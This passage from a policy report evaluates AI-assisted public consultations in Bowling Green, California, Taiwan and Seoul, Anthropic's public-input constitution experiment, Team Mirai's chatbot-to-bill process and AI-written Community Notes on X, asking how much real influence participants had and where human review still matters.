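The volunteer groups reviewed the results, combined them with their own ideas and wrote recommendations. InnoEngine, the consultancy that had worked with Jigsaw to run the conversation, condensed the recommendations into nine priority initiatives. BG 2050 presented these to the Fiscal Court, the county's governing body, on 30 April 2026.

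A second document, dated 8 April 2026, is based more closely on the votes. In it, BG 2050 (2026) sorted residents' ideas by the chapters of the county's next comprehensive plan, which will guide zoning and public investment from 2027. It used a "consensus index" to separate ideas that all groups of voters liked, ideas that all groups disliked and ideas that divided the groups. Residents agreed on protecting farmland, helping start-ups and building more pavements, but were divided over fluoride and nuclear energy. Support for cycle lanes and trails became more mixed when a project required a large tax increase or took space from cars, which suggests that some of the agreement depended on leaving out such trade-offs.

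Comparing the two documents shows how much the volunteers and consultants could shape the result. Both include help for start-ups and protection of the natural landscape. The analysis calls walkability one of the clearest priorities in the dataset and traffic on Scottsville Road one of the most immediate concerns, but the short descriptions of the nine initiatives mention neither. They do mention a larger convention centre, an indoor sports complex and a place on the Bourbon Trail. Residents could not tell from those descriptions which items came from the public vote and which from the volunteers.

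Google Cloud reports that 83% of surveyed residents believed the AI-generated report would lead to a better plan. That figure comes from the supplier and measures what residents expected, not whether the plan improved. A fair test would also account for what leaders already knew. *The Bowling Green Civic Assembly Report* describes an earlier Polis conversation in the city, with over 2,000 participants, that also found agreement on traffic and local development.

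### Los Angeles after the fires

California's Office of Data and Innovation runs Engaged California, a programme for online public discussion. Its first round asked people affected by the Eaton and Palisades wildfires of January 2025 what the recovery should put first. The state invited more than 3,000 people, and Engaged California's *What we heard* reports that over 900 took part. Participants were self-selected and unpaid.

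In the first phase, from March to 16 May 2025, participants rated ten topics and left 1,289 comments. Staff used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, to look for themes. Engaged California's *Surfacing top issues for rebuilding LA* explains that staff worded the prompts in several ways and focused on answers that came up often across the different wordings. This makes the results less dependent on how any one prompt is worded, but it can filter out rare concerns.

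Experts in policy and disaster relief, working with community leaders and generative AI, then turned the comments into 19 policy options. The state often calls these options "recommendations", which can give the impression that residents wrote them. Residents supplied the comments and later cast 3,977 votes on the finished options in an online discussion, or about 209 per option. If the figure of 900 covers both phases, fewer than one in four participants voted on a typical option.

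Engaged California's *LA aligns on recovery plans* lists the five options with the highest support scores and what officials were doing about each. Each score is an average on a scale from strong opposition to strong support, not the share of people in favour.

| Priority | Average support | What officials listed in response |
|---|---|---|
| Bury power lines and prevent equipment fires | 92% | A state order from March 2025 to speed up the work; construction already under way |
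| Improve water systems for firefighting | 87% | Full storage tanks; a planned change to the fire code so that people can rebuild during upgrades |
| Emergency communications that work when phone networks fail | 86% | An outside review of alerts; more training and testing |
| A catalogue of financial support | 82% | $3 billion in federal aid and loans; over $100 million in state mortgage relief |
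| Teams to guide people through permits | 82% | One-stop centres; a target of 30 days for permits |

This reply is more detailed than most consultations receive, but some of the responses don't address what participants asked for. Participants wanted backup networks, such as radio links between devices, for when phone masts go down, while the county and city mainly described better alert messages. Participants also wanted a single list of aid programmes, and officials told them how much money was available. The one-stop centres came closest to what participants requested, and officials reported that the centres had helped more than 12,000 people. The state also described its work on mental health but did not address the other 14 options individually.

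Some of the actions came before the advice. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the order on power lines in March 2025, when the first phase was beginning and nobody had voted on the options. In mid-July, while the process was still running, the Governor of California (2025) listed the mortgage fund as an action already taken. The participants' 92% support cannot have caused the order on power lines, though it may have helped officials defend the work.

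The five priorities also avoid the hardest disagreements. In the first phase, residents disagreed about whether new homes should have gas, whether to allow denser housing in a fire zone, and who should pay for new infrastructure. The state promised to deal with such trade-offs in the second phase, but "Bury power lines whenever possible" does not specify who would pay. Another of the 19 options combined denser housing with faster permits, so someone who voted for it may have supported only one of them.

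The Office of Data and Innovation's *LA wildfire survivors align on action plan to rebuild* quotes praise from people at the Carnegie Endowment and the Berggruen Institute, which both advise the programme. Their comments help explain what the designers hoped to achieve, but they are not an evaluation.

### California's state employees

In the second round, the state asked its employees how to make government more efficient. It hoped to involve 247,000 of them, according to the Office of Data and Innovation's *California to engage 247,000 state employees to create new innovations*. Over ten weeks, 1,469 employees (0.6%) took part and left 2,477 anonymous comments. Most participants worked below managerial level.

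According to the Office of Data and Innovation's *How we used AI to lift the voices of California state employees*, the team first planned in this round to have a language model extract a problem and a solution from each comment, count the solutions and announce the winners. The plan failed because employees wrote long answers that mixed several ideas with background and feelings, and the extracted solutions were too varied to match and count.

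The team changed its goal from ranking solutions to organising comments. Researchers sorted a random sample by hand and drafted a list of categories, which grew into 10 themes and 65 subthemes. AI then labelled the remaining comments, and engineers compared its labels with the researchers'. Most comments received four subthemes or fewer, but the model sometimes gave a confusing comment all 65. More precise definitions and prompts reduced the problem, and staff labelled the last difficult comments themselves. They published the labelled comments so that outsiders can check the sorting.

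The largest categories were communication, recruitment and retention, and better processes. In February 2026 the Office of Data and Innovation's *State employees share ideas on making California government more efficient* (2026) listed what the state was doing in these areas. Its main example was the Governor's Innovation Fellows, a group of employees who work on improving services. But the state launched the Fellows in July 2025, and CalHR's *Sign up now to create a more efficient, effective, and engaged government* (2025) shows that the state's personnel department did not email the workforce to invite ideas until 5 August. A stronger example of the comments' influence is a new network for employees who want to try different ways of working, which the state says it created because of demand in the comments.

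Three of the Fellows, Thai, Vang and Yan, later wrote in *Turning Engaged California ideas into future state projects* that the state had no shared way to review more than 2,600 ideas, which made the ideas hard to compare or connect to future work. They built a framework that weighs an idea's public value against the effort required and how ready a department is to act. The next group of Fellows is using it with the Department of General Services to update documents for small businesses and firms owned by disabled veterans.

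The consultation did lead to the framework, but the state built it after employees had sent in their ideas. If the state had set up a review procedure and chosen the departments to handle the ideas beforehand, it could have asked for the details it needed, such as who would benefit and what could be tested.

### California's round on AI

In May 2026 California opened Engaged California to all its residents for the first time and asked them how AI was affecting their work and the economy, and what the government should do. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time* (2026) promised that the answers would "inform and guide" state leaders, but not that each proposal would get a reply.

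The public questionnaire ran from 7 May to 2 July, according to Engaged California's *Impact of AI on work* (2026). The state then held online discussions in small groups. The Office of Data and Innovation planned to choose the members by lottery from people who had answered the questionnaire and wanted to take part, according to its *California wants to hear from you on AI*. The organisers aimed for a group that reflected the state's workforce, but everyone in the draw had therefore already shown an interest in the topic. Over 2,700 people took part in the questionnaire and discussions, according to Engaged California's *What we heard*, in a state with nearly 40 million residents.

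According to Government Technology, AI served the same two purposes as in the employees' round. Staff could ask a language model questions about the comments in plain language, and AI helped to categorise and synthesise them for the final report.

The governor announced the report on 13 October 2026. The announcement, carried by Newsroom America as *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026), lists the three themes with the strongest support: making AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for safe use. The state had asked mainly about jobs, but none of these themes is about jobs. Participants may have widened the agenda themselves, which would be a point in the programme's favour, because a questionnaire with fixed answers about employment would have missed these concerns.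 But broad themes are easy to support. A legislator who wants to hold companies accountable still has to decide who can sue, for what harm, and what defences a company would have.

California was making AI policy throughout this period. In May, while the questionnaire was open, the Governor of California (2026) announced that the questionnaire's results would inform all the work under a new executive order. On 30 September, two weeks before the report came out, he signed new protections for workers (Governor of California, *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger*, 2026). The October announcement presented the residents' views as an addition to existing laws.

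In November the state published detailed proposals for independent oversight of AI companies, enforceable safety standards and emergency shutdowns of dangerous models. These overlap with what residents wanted. But they grew out of a separate executive order in September and drew on state agencies and independent experts, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). The overlap alone does not show that residents influenced the proposals, and the state would have to identify which ones it added or changed because of the residents' views.

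The timing also weakens the promise to listen. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, less than three months after the residents' report appeared. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to move quickly on the November proposals, but that pledge does not commit him to answer the report.

### Taiwan's deliberation on AI and information

On 23 March 2024, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs held an online deliberation on how to use AI against false information, deepfakes and forged media. One topic was whether large platforms should regulate themselves more strictly, according to *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab.

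Recruitment began with text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers, according to Tang, who was then digital minister. Tang later described the 447 participants as statistically the same as the wider population. That cannot be true of the participants as a whole, because Participedia records that 12 of the 44 discussion groups consisted of people working in digital fields. The other 32 groups, which consisted of general citizens, could have matched the population more closely.

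Participants met in groups of about ten on Stanford's online platform. Tang stresses that AI only facilitated the discussion, and that people had to persuade the others in their group before an idea could go further. The event used Deliberative Polling, in which participants answer the same questions before and after discussion, and 436 people completed both surveys.

The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* page describes the outcome as a detailed exchange about balancing self-regulation with government oversight. More surprisingly, according to its survey results, deliberation slightly reduced support for strict rules. The "before" figures below are calculated from the changes in the ministry's published results.

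| Proposal | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large platforms should bear the main responsibility for information integrity | 88.5% | 85.3% | −3.2 points |
| The government should impose substantial fines on platforms that harm it by misusing AI | 89.9% | 85.5% | −4.4 points |

Nearly nine in ten participants favoured regulating platforms before the deliberation, so it did not produce that consensus, and an ordinary survey would have given the government much the same information. The discussion added evidence that the support survived exposure to opposing arguments. This is valuable to a legislator who expects opposition from the platforms, but it is a smaller achievement than finding agreement where there had been none.

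Taiwan's parliament passed an anti-fraud law in July 2024 that put duties on platforms carrying advertisements. Documents from the time suggest that the deliberation was less directly connected to the law than Tang's later account suggests. Tang has described the deliberation as a response to fraudulent advertisements made with AI, but its official subject was information integrity, of which fraud is only one part. The Ministry of Digital Affairs called the citizens' views "important references" for AI policy, and announced a meeting in late April to discuss projects for evaluating AI.

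The government was also concerned about fraud long before the event. *Taiwan Counters FIMI* (Yu, 2024), a study of the state's response to foreign information manipulation, reports that government and parliamentary priorities shifted fundamentally towards fighting fraud in 2022. Taiwan would therefore probably have legislated without the deliberation. Citizens could still have influenced particular clauses, but showing this would require comparing drafts of the law from before and after March 2024.

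Stanford helped to organise the event and supplied the platform, so the surveys were not independent of the organisers. The surveys also cannot separate the effect of the AI facilitator from that of the briefing videos or the discussion.

### A district assembly in Seoul

A district of Seoul held a climate assembly of 50 residents, and AI sorted contributions from people outside the assembly. This assembly is separate from South Korea's national Climate Citizens' Assembly, which has 200 members. The national assembly first met in Seoul on 16 May 2026, according to Mehr Demokratie's *The citizens' assembly that is here to stay*, and its founders may make it permanent.

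The case illustrates a design rather than a result, because reliable details are lacking on what the 50 members recommended and how the district replied. The design's advantage over Bowling Green's is that a small group with time to study the subject can ask what a popular idea would cost and compare it with others, which people voting on single sentences cannot easily do. Its weak point is the handover from the public to the assembly, where the AI could drop a concern. To find out whether the wider public had any influence, an evaluator would need to see which themes reached the members and which recommendations drew on those themes.

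### What the governments would probably have done anyway

The table uses the Democracy Levels, on which L1 means advice only.

| Case | Level | Comparison group | Who assessed it | Documented uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowling Green | L1 | None reported | The supplier, with a survey of residents | Votes sorted for use in the 2027 plan; nine initiatives presented to the county |
| California: fires | L1 | None reported | The state and its partners | Replies on five priorities, including work that had already begun |
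| California: employees | L1 | None reported | The state | A review framework, a staff network and one project under way |
| California: AI | L1 | None reported | The state | A general promise to use the results |
| Taiwan | L1 | None reported; same people surveyed before and after | The organisers | Views called "important references"; no clear link to the later law |
| Seoul district | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |

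Where there is enough evidence to judge, governments asked for advice and promised to consider it. A promise to "inform and guide" is almost impossible to break, so governments risk little by making it, and whether they kept it is not a useful test. The assessments in the table come from organisers, partners or suppliers, and none had a comparison group, so they can't be used to determine what AI added.

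Dates provide the best available evidence of what would have happened without the consultations.

| Government measure | When it began | When participants gave their views |
|---|---|---|
| California's order to speed up burying power lines | March 2025 | Voted on the options after 16 May 2025 |
| California's Innovation Fellows | July 2025 | From August 2025 |
| California's new AI protections for workers | Signed 30 September 2026 | May 2026 onwards; report published 13 October 2026 |
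| Taiwan's shift of priority towards fraud | 2022 | March 2024 |

In the first, second and fourth rows, the government had acted before participants spoke. The third row is less clear, because officials could read answers to the questionnaire before publishing the report, but legislators had to write and debate the measures during the same months. When a government starts work on a measure before consulting the public, the measure's existence is not evidence that the consultation influenced it. The consultation may still have had an effect, since public support can speed up a project or protect it from cuts.

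The pilots most clearly affected how officials handle ideas. California's employees prompted the creation of a method for reviewing suggestions and a network of staff, and Bowling Green's planners now have residents' votes sorted by chapter. These results are modest, but the consultations plausibly caused them, because the review method and the sorted votes would have had no purpose without the public's contributions.

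Stronger evidence would be a government dropping something it wanted, or adopting something it had resisted, after participants disagreed with it. One place to look for this is Bowling Green, where residents reacted badly to branding the city as an "AI capital" and to more billboards along the motorway, and wanted sewers and drainage in place before new building. If the county publishes its earlier intentions on these points, anyone could compare them with the 2027 plan.

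## Systems built into an organisation's own decisions

The governments in the advisory pilots could collect people's views and then carry on as planned. That is harder when the collective result feeds directly into an organisation's ordinary work, such as training an AI model, drafting bills or displaying posts. Anthropic, the Japanese party Team Mirai and the social network X have each built such a link, but they differ in how much discretion they keep. Anthropic's staff chose which of the public's principles to use, and Team Mirai's lawmakers choose which proposals to submit. On X, a correction can appear under a post without any employee's approval.

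### One clause in Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic trains its Claude models using Constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. Anthropic itself chose the principles it published in 2023, drawing on sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. It then worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that studies public input into technology, to test whether the public could supply the principles instead. They gathered people's views on how AI should behave, and Anthropic trained a new model on them.

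Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) reports that about 1,000 US adults used Polis to vote on rules for a chatbot and could add their own. The participants were roughly representative by age, gender, income and region. Staff turned the results into a "public constitution" and trained a research model on it.

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) compared a model trained on the public's principles with one trained on the company's own. The public's version showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well on tests of language, maths and helpfulness. These tests do not show whether it behaved as the participants wanted.

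The research model did not become a product. For the Claude 3 models, released in 2024, Anthropic added one principle from the project to its existing constitution. The principle encourages respect for disability rights. The project's influence was small, but the evidence for it is clearer than in most of the government pilots because Anthropic itself named the project as the principle's source.

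Anthropic kept every other decision. It set the question, edited the public's statements, trained the model and chose the one clause after seeing the results. Participants could not require it to use anything they produced, so the exercise stayed at about L1. Anthropic can also remove the clause or stop consulting the public without asking anyone.

Newer work has not given the public more power over Claude. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a long document that explains how Claude should behave and why. The company reasoned that models need to apply broad principles rather than mechanically follow specific rules (Fortune, 2026). This may improve the model's judgement, but it makes the Polis method harder to use, because changing one part of a long argument may create a conflict with another part, while a short, popular rule can simply be added to a list. Public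 input would now need a drafting stage, like the expert review and second round in Konya and colleagues' process.

*Examining Constitutional AI*, by Skeadas, Levine and colleagues, considers what it means to call Anthropic's document for Claude a constitution, and recommends that Anthropic cite human rights law in it. The name could mislead people about who holds power. A country's constitution usually limits the government and is hard for the government to change alone, but Anthropic can rewrite Claude's whenever it likes.

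### From a chatbot to a bill in Japan

Takahiro Anno, an engineer and novelist, founded Team Mirai in 2025. The party won one seat in Japan's upper house that July and eleven in the lower house in February 2026, with almost 7% of the vote. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation* describes how a citizen's complaint can become a bill:

1. A citizen describes a problem to a chatbot, which asks follow-up questions.
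2. The AI writes a summary and drafts a policy proposal.
3. The citizen checks the summary, and the party receives it only if the citizen confirms that it matches their experience.
4. Other citizens can back the idea. With enough support, it becomes an official party proposal.
5. The party's lawmakers may submit the proposal to parliament.

The third step is a better safeguard than Habermolt's option to correct an agent afterwards, because no summary is passed on until it has been checked. But each citizen can vouch only for their own summary. If the party later merges 500 summaries into one proposal, someone still has to check whether the merged text is faithful to all of them.

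The party also uses AI to interview people about bills already before parliament. *Rewiring Democracy Now*, on the blog Schneier on Security, reports that the party's app had held more than 8,200 interviews on about 15 topics by 7 December 2025. They lasted about 5,000 hours, an average of 37 minutes each. One person working eight hours a day would need 625 days to listen to them all, so a small party could not offer this without AI. Because the party invites people through social media, the interviews can provide arguments but can't measure what Japanese voters want.

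Nearly a third of the interview time went to one bill that would have reduced the number of seats in parliament. Long interviews about a bill are useful to a lawmaker who has to vote on it, but without a record of the party's earlier position, no one can tell whether the interviews changed it.

Many of the party's own bills are small and uncontroversial. The Cooperative AI Foundation gives the examples of extending HPV vaccination to men and improving school support for children with learning disabilities. Published accounts do not say how many bills the party has submitted or passed, so it is not yet clear how often a conversation becomes law. Team Mirai also needs support from members outside the party to introduce an ordinary bill in the lower house, because Japan's Diet Law requires the support of at least 20 members and the party has eleven there.

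Team Mirai takes no position of its own on divisive issues. It puts them to a direct vote and acts only if there is consensus. This rule suits the party's own proposals, which it can choose not to make, but is harder to apply to other parties' bills, which a lawmaker has to support, oppose or abstain on. In a close vote, even abstaining can decide the result.

The party faced such a choice in July 2026 over a bill to establish a second capital, a signature policy of one of the two governing parties. Opposition parties were against it. According to Jiji Press' *Team Mirai Faces Challenge of How to Confront Takaichi Govt* (2026), Team Mirai decided to vote for the bill after the governing coalition agreed to add a provision on information technology. A lawmaker from a rival party said Team Mirai was playing into the coalition's hands. Such deals are ordinary in parliament, and this one may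 have improved the bill, but it was a bargain between politicians on a contested question. It shows that the route from chatbot to proposal covers only part of what the party does in parliament.

Team Mirai's leaders can change the route or close it. They run the chatbot, decide how much support is enough and choose what to submit. *Japan's Team Mirai Uses Tech to Bolster Democracy, Not Undermine It*, also on Schneier on Security, reports that the party now has about $5 million in public funding. It also reports Anno's statement that the dominant Liberal Democratic Party has agreed to use two of Team Mirai's other tools, one that explains bills to the public and one that tracks political money. The software is open source, so another party could copy it if Team Mirai stopped, but not the lawmakers' willingness to act on the results, which depends on the leadership and, at elections, on the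 voters.

### How a note appears on X

Community Notes gives its participants more direct influence. Volunteers on X, formerly Twitter, write short corrections to posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate them. A note appears under the post only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. The software estimates each rater's viewpoint from past ratings, so praise from one political side is not enough. This is a form of bridging, but it uses a continuous scale of opinion where Polis uses fixed groups.

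The formula also makes it hard for a note to appear with few ratings. Let *r* be how much more helpful raters found the note, on average, than their usual generosity and viewpoint would predict. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, shows that a note with *k* ratings passes the main test only if

*r* ≥ 0.40 × (1 + 8.97/*k*).

With 10 ratings, *r* must be at least 0.76, but with 50 ratings 0.47 is enough. This rule guards against a handful of friends publishing a note, but good notes can wait indefinitely if too few people look at them. Laprevotte found that about 9% of notes reach the public, on average 26 hours after the original post.

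### When AI began writing the notes

X opened Community Notes to AI writers in 2025 and admitted the first that September. Outsiders can build these writers, but each has to pass automated quality checks and then earn a larger daily quota by writing notes that raters like. People rate AI-written notes through the same process as any others. Since February 2026, X has also let its own model, Grok, draft notes that contributors rate and help to revise, as *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) explains.

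AI's share of the published notes grew quickly. The earliest figures come from *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the R Street Institute, a US think tank. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, counted the notes in May 2026. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) gives X's own figures for June. DiResta (2026) gives the most recent count in *Briefing*, written with two Indicator journalists.

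| Period | Writers counted | Share of all notes shown to the public |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 to March 2026 | 24 AI accounts | 13.9% |
| First three weeks of May 2026 | The eight leading AI accounts | 50.3% |
| June 2026 | X's own AI writer | 52% |
| September 2026 | Six accounts run by X's AI writer | 55% |

X created Community Notes so that users, rather than the company, would decide what counts as misleading. In May, Indicator thought that the power to correct posts was passing to a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers. In the autumn it became clear that X itself ran the accounts that wrote most of the published notes. Users still rate the notes, and their ratings determine which ones are published.

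AI writers have extended the system's reach. According to Miller and colleagues, the number of notes shown each day rose by 86% in the year after they arrived. Of the posts that had a published note in June, 42% had notes only from AI and 30% only from people. The 42% figure suggests that AI covers many posts that volunteers would have left without a note, although some volunteers may have seen a good AI note and decided not to write their own.

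Whether AI writes better notes depends on the comparison. R Street found that 18.0% of AI notes appeared publicly, compared with 8.9% of human ones. But AI writers choose from posts that users have already flagged, which tend to attract more raters. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) avoided this problem by comparing notes on the same posts. Of the 1,614 notes its AI wrote between November 2025 and January 2026, 13.1% appeared, compared with 18.0% of the human notes. The human success rate on these posts was about twice the average R Street found, so the choice of posts probably explains much of AI's apparent advantage.

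Li and Bakker's AI notes were at a disadvantage because the AI had no access to a post until enough users had flagged it. Its notes usually arrived after the human ones and received a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the human notes. When the researchers counted only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher, at 0.21 compared with 0.18. Raters on the left, in the centre and on the right all marked a larger share of the AI notes as helpful. The preference was mild, though. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on one post, the two ratings were equal 71% of the time, and the AI note was rated higher in 54% of the remaining cases.

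By September, X's AI writers had a success rate of about 9%, counting notes they had deleted. DiResta describes this rate as similar to that of other leading AI writers and worse than that of some of the most prolific human writers. X's writers lead in published notes mainly because they write so many.

### Accuracy and effect

Approval from raters does not establish that a note is accurate. The best-known accuracy figure, which Miller and colleagues cite, comes from a 2024 study in which 97% of a sample of notes about Covid-19 vaccines were judged entirely accurate. That study covered only one subject and predates the AI writers. Li and Bakker found that their AI cited more credible sources than people did, but raters who disliked a note were about equally likely to call it incorrect whether AI or a person had written it. Independently checking the accuracy of a random sample of current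 AI notes would be more informative than either result.

The evidence that notes reduce spread is stronger for single posts than for the whole platform. Miller and colleagues cite one study in which reposts fell by 46% once a note was attached, and another that found a 62% reduction in spread. But Laprevotte summarises research showing that notes have historically appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement has already happened. If a note cuts the remaining 20% by 46%, it prevents only about 9% of the total (0.20 × 0.46). Writing notes faster could therefore do more good than writing them better, as long as people also rate them faster.

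### Why people should keep the rating

Human raters are good at judging whether a post needs a correction at all, which AI writers get wrong more often than anything else. In Li and Bakker's test, people who disliked an AI note said it was unnecessary 37% of the time, compared with 26% for human notes. The AI tended to take jokes and opinions literally. R Street gives the example of a note that correctly identified the origin of a meme character, under a post that was only a joke. A second model that also takes jokes literally might approve such a note.

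Having people rate the notes also limits X's power. X owns the platform, runs the largest AI writer and trains Grok, which writes the notes. If Grok also rated them, X would control a correction from first draft to publication.

That limit is weaker than it seems, because models decide which notes people get to rate. According to Miller and colleagues' figures for June, X's writer produced drafts for about 240,000 posts, counting repeat attempts. It submitted notes on about 40,000 of them, and about 3,600 received a note that the public could see. Software therefore discarded roughly five out of six drafts before any volunteer saw them. Another model can delete a note after only three ratings if it predicts from them that the note will fail.

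X trained these filters on volunteers' past decisions, so the community influences them. But a filter that predicts approval from past decisions may reject a note about a new kind of claim, even when people would have welcomed the note. Anyone who copies this design should send a random sample of the rejected drafts to raters. If raters approve many of them, the filter is making decisions that people should make.

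### The raters' workload

In an advisory process, officials can leave suggestions unread, and participants may never know. On X the backlog is visible, because a note without enough ratings does not appear. DiResta reports that 88% of notes are waiting for more ratings. That share has been fairly stable for three years, so AI has neither created the backlog nor cleared it.

Many of the waiting notes would probably pass with more ratings. Laprevotte examined 529,847 notes that had failed only the main test and found that a third would pass if further ratings resembled the ones they already had. Among the older notes in that third, 44% received no more ratings from established raters after the first day, so waiting longer would not have helped them.

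The workload is large even under modest assumptions. R Street assumes that a rating takes 1.5 minutes, and a note needs about ten ratings to appear. Rating one note ten times for each of the 40,000 posts would take volunteers about 10,000 hours a month. Over seven months, volunteers also spent an estimated 6,900 hours marking AI notes as unnecessary.

X's filters reduce this burden. In June its AI writer produced 52% of the published notes while using 22% of the ratings. Another remedy is Laprevotte's proposed rule, which would publish a note sooner if it had more support and less opposition, on both political sides, than several notes X had already published. In a replay of 857,256 past notes, the rule published 35,945 that X had not, and a broad sample of raters judged them about as helpful as the notes that only X's system had published. But the rule missed a quarter of the notes X did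 publish, so it would work better as an addition to the current rule than as a replacement.

Paying for more AI writers without finding more raters mostly lengthens the queue of notes awaiting ratings, and it may also discourage people from writing. Research that Laprevotte cites found that people whose first note appeared were far more likely to write another, but most writers never have that experience. Indicator reports that the number of people writing notes each month fell by 8.4%, in a year when the programme shrank worldwide but grew in Japan. The depot council would have the same problem if it promised that residents would vote on every suggestion and then used AI to generate hundreds.

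### Strategic behaviour

A published note can embarrass a politician or hurt a business within hours, so people have a reason to manipulate the ratings. The bridging rule makes it hard for one side to get a note published, but easier to block one. In simulations that Laprevotte cites, a coordinated group of 5% to 20% of raters could suppress helpful notes that it targeted.

Some campaigns have tried to remove notes from public view. The Columbia Journalism Review describes a Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers whose owner asked them to rate a public note as unhelpful. The note lost its public status after about a day. Indicator found signs of a coordinated effort that appears to have reduced the visible notes on 84 posts by Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, and other Conservative accounts, but it could not establish who was responsible.

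Influence is also uneven when users don't coordinate. *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) shows that a small minority of users produce a disproportionate share of the ratings. This matters more on X, where the count of ratings is itself the decision, than in an advisory process, where an official can discount a few very active people before deciding. Advisory consultations attract manipulation too, but the British officials could remove the fake responses on vaping before they acted.

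Honest disagreement can have the same effect as an organised campaign. After the Los Angeles mayoral primary in June 2026, posts claimed that a batch of 24,000 votes contained none for the conservative candidate Spencer Pratt. One post received 4.6 million views. DiResta reports in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* that dozens of people wrote notes correcting the claim, but none appeared. In *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) studied 1.9 million notes and compared how the system works in 13 countries. They conclude that the design itself leaves polarising posts under-moderated.

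Better writing cannot fully solve this problem. DiResta built an AI writer to correct election rumours and found that accurate, neutrally worded notes may still fail to win over raters. Team Mirai's consensus rule similarly leads to no action on the questions that divide people most. On X, the absence of a note is also hard to interpret, because the post may be accurate, nobody may have rated its proposed notes, or the two sides may disagree about them. An organisation that uses a bridging rule should publish these cases separately and decide in advance who acts when agreement is impossible and delay does harm.

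### Who controls Community Notes

X can change the rules or end the programme. It sets the threshold for publication, approves AI writers and decides how many notes each may submit, from 10 a day for a newcomer to 500 for the most successful. It has tightened the rating requirements before, and in late 2025 it added a second scoring model that can publish notes with fewer ratings. The volunteers have no formal say over this system, even though the individual notes it produces have something close to binding force.

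X publishes the scoring code and ratings for Community Notes, which is more than most organisations do. Almost every independent finding about the system depends on those data. Outsiders used them to discover how few accounts were writing the notes, but could not identify who ran the accounts because contributors use pseudonyms. An organisation that takes part in its own process should disclose its participation from the start.

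X's dual role also affects competition between writers. Miller and colleagues stress that X's writer uses only the public interface and has the same quotas as everyone else. DiResta points out that outsiders have to pay for access to Grok or to posts on X, which X's engineers get free. An unpaid volunteer working under the same rules would still lack the means to draft 240,000 notes in a month.

The volunteers' main power is to stop rating. Without new ratings, no new note could appear, whoever had written it.

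## Moving from a pilot to routine use

Suppose residents in the depot pilot write a plan for the yard, the council carries out most of it, and councillors want to use the same process for parks, bus shelters and the yearly budget. The council can reach more people, cover more decisions and make the process permanent without giving residents more power over each decision than they had in the pilot. But the tool has only been shown to work for one summer with the keenest staff watching it, and it would now have to work every year with whichever staff are available.

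### Five directions of growth

*Five Dimensions of Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (McKinney and Chwalisz, 2025) describes five directions in which deliberation can scale, including adding participants, which is what people usually mean by "scaling". It gives examples of how AI could help with each, and the third column of the table follows those examples.

| Direction | In the depot city | What AI can make cheaper | What AI leaves unchanged |
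|---|---|---|---|
| More participants | 500 members instead of 50 | Facilitating groups, sorting contributions | The hours each person gives |
| Higher levels of government | A European assembly on land use | Translation and interpreting | Finding a body that will respond |
| More processes | Assemblies on parks, buses and the budget | Invitation letters, procurement papers | Officials' time to answer each result |
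| More impact | The council relies on assemblies as a matter of course | Writing and publicising recommendations | Politicians' willingness to act |
| Better deliberation | Members hear views that the group had missed | Accessible briefings, spotting absent views | Trust between members |

AI saves the most work when the council wants more participants or more processes, because both add routine work. It helps least when the council wants the results to have more impact. McKinney and Chwalisz question whether technology is the right approach to that goal, since persuading an institution to act on results takes many conversations, typically across party lines. California's consultation of its employees fits this view, since AI helped sort the comments but the state had no shared way to review the ideas.

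The directions can also compete for money. With 500 places to fill, the council could hold one assembly of 500 people or ten assemblies of 50 on different subjects. The large assembly would measure opinion more precisely, with a margin of error of about 4 points instead of 14, but an ordinary survey could do that for less. The ten small assemblies would let residents influence ten decisions, and the council would have to answer ten sets of recommendations. McKinney and Chwalisz worry that very large processes lose the trust that members build over coffee or while walking between venues. They base this on experience rather than measurements, and they do not oppose experiments with larger groups.

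Low cost alone is a poor reason to automate a task. Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, classify tasks by what participants lose when software does them. Participants lose almost nothing when software handles transcription, translation, captioning and scheduling. When it drafts a summary, they miss some work they would have learned from, but they can still revise the draft. The researchers argue that handing over facilitation or sensemaking removes the activity that makes the exercise deliberation. Their test is whether people could still do the task if the tool disappeared. Few developers have run that test, so the classification rests mainly on argument.

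### Why results shrink after a pilot

Al-Ubaydli, List and Suskind (2017), in *What Can We Learn from Experiments?*, report that effects found in small trials commonly shrink substantially at a larger scale, and examine why. Most of their examples come from education, health and business. A council can use these examples to decide what to check, but not to predict how far its own results will fall.

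Pilot results may not carry over to routine use, because pilots attract willing hosts. A council that volunteers for a trial probably wants to answer its residents, but one that joins on a ministry's orders may not. Pilot participants can also be unrepresentative. *The Science of Using Science* (Al-Ubaydli, List and Suskind, 2019) describes trials in which fortified salt reduced anaemia. A later study of a broader population found no effect, perhaps because the earlier trials had concentrated on adolescent women. In its second trial, the depot council could choose departments by lot, including some that would rather not take part, and report the reluctant departments' results separately.

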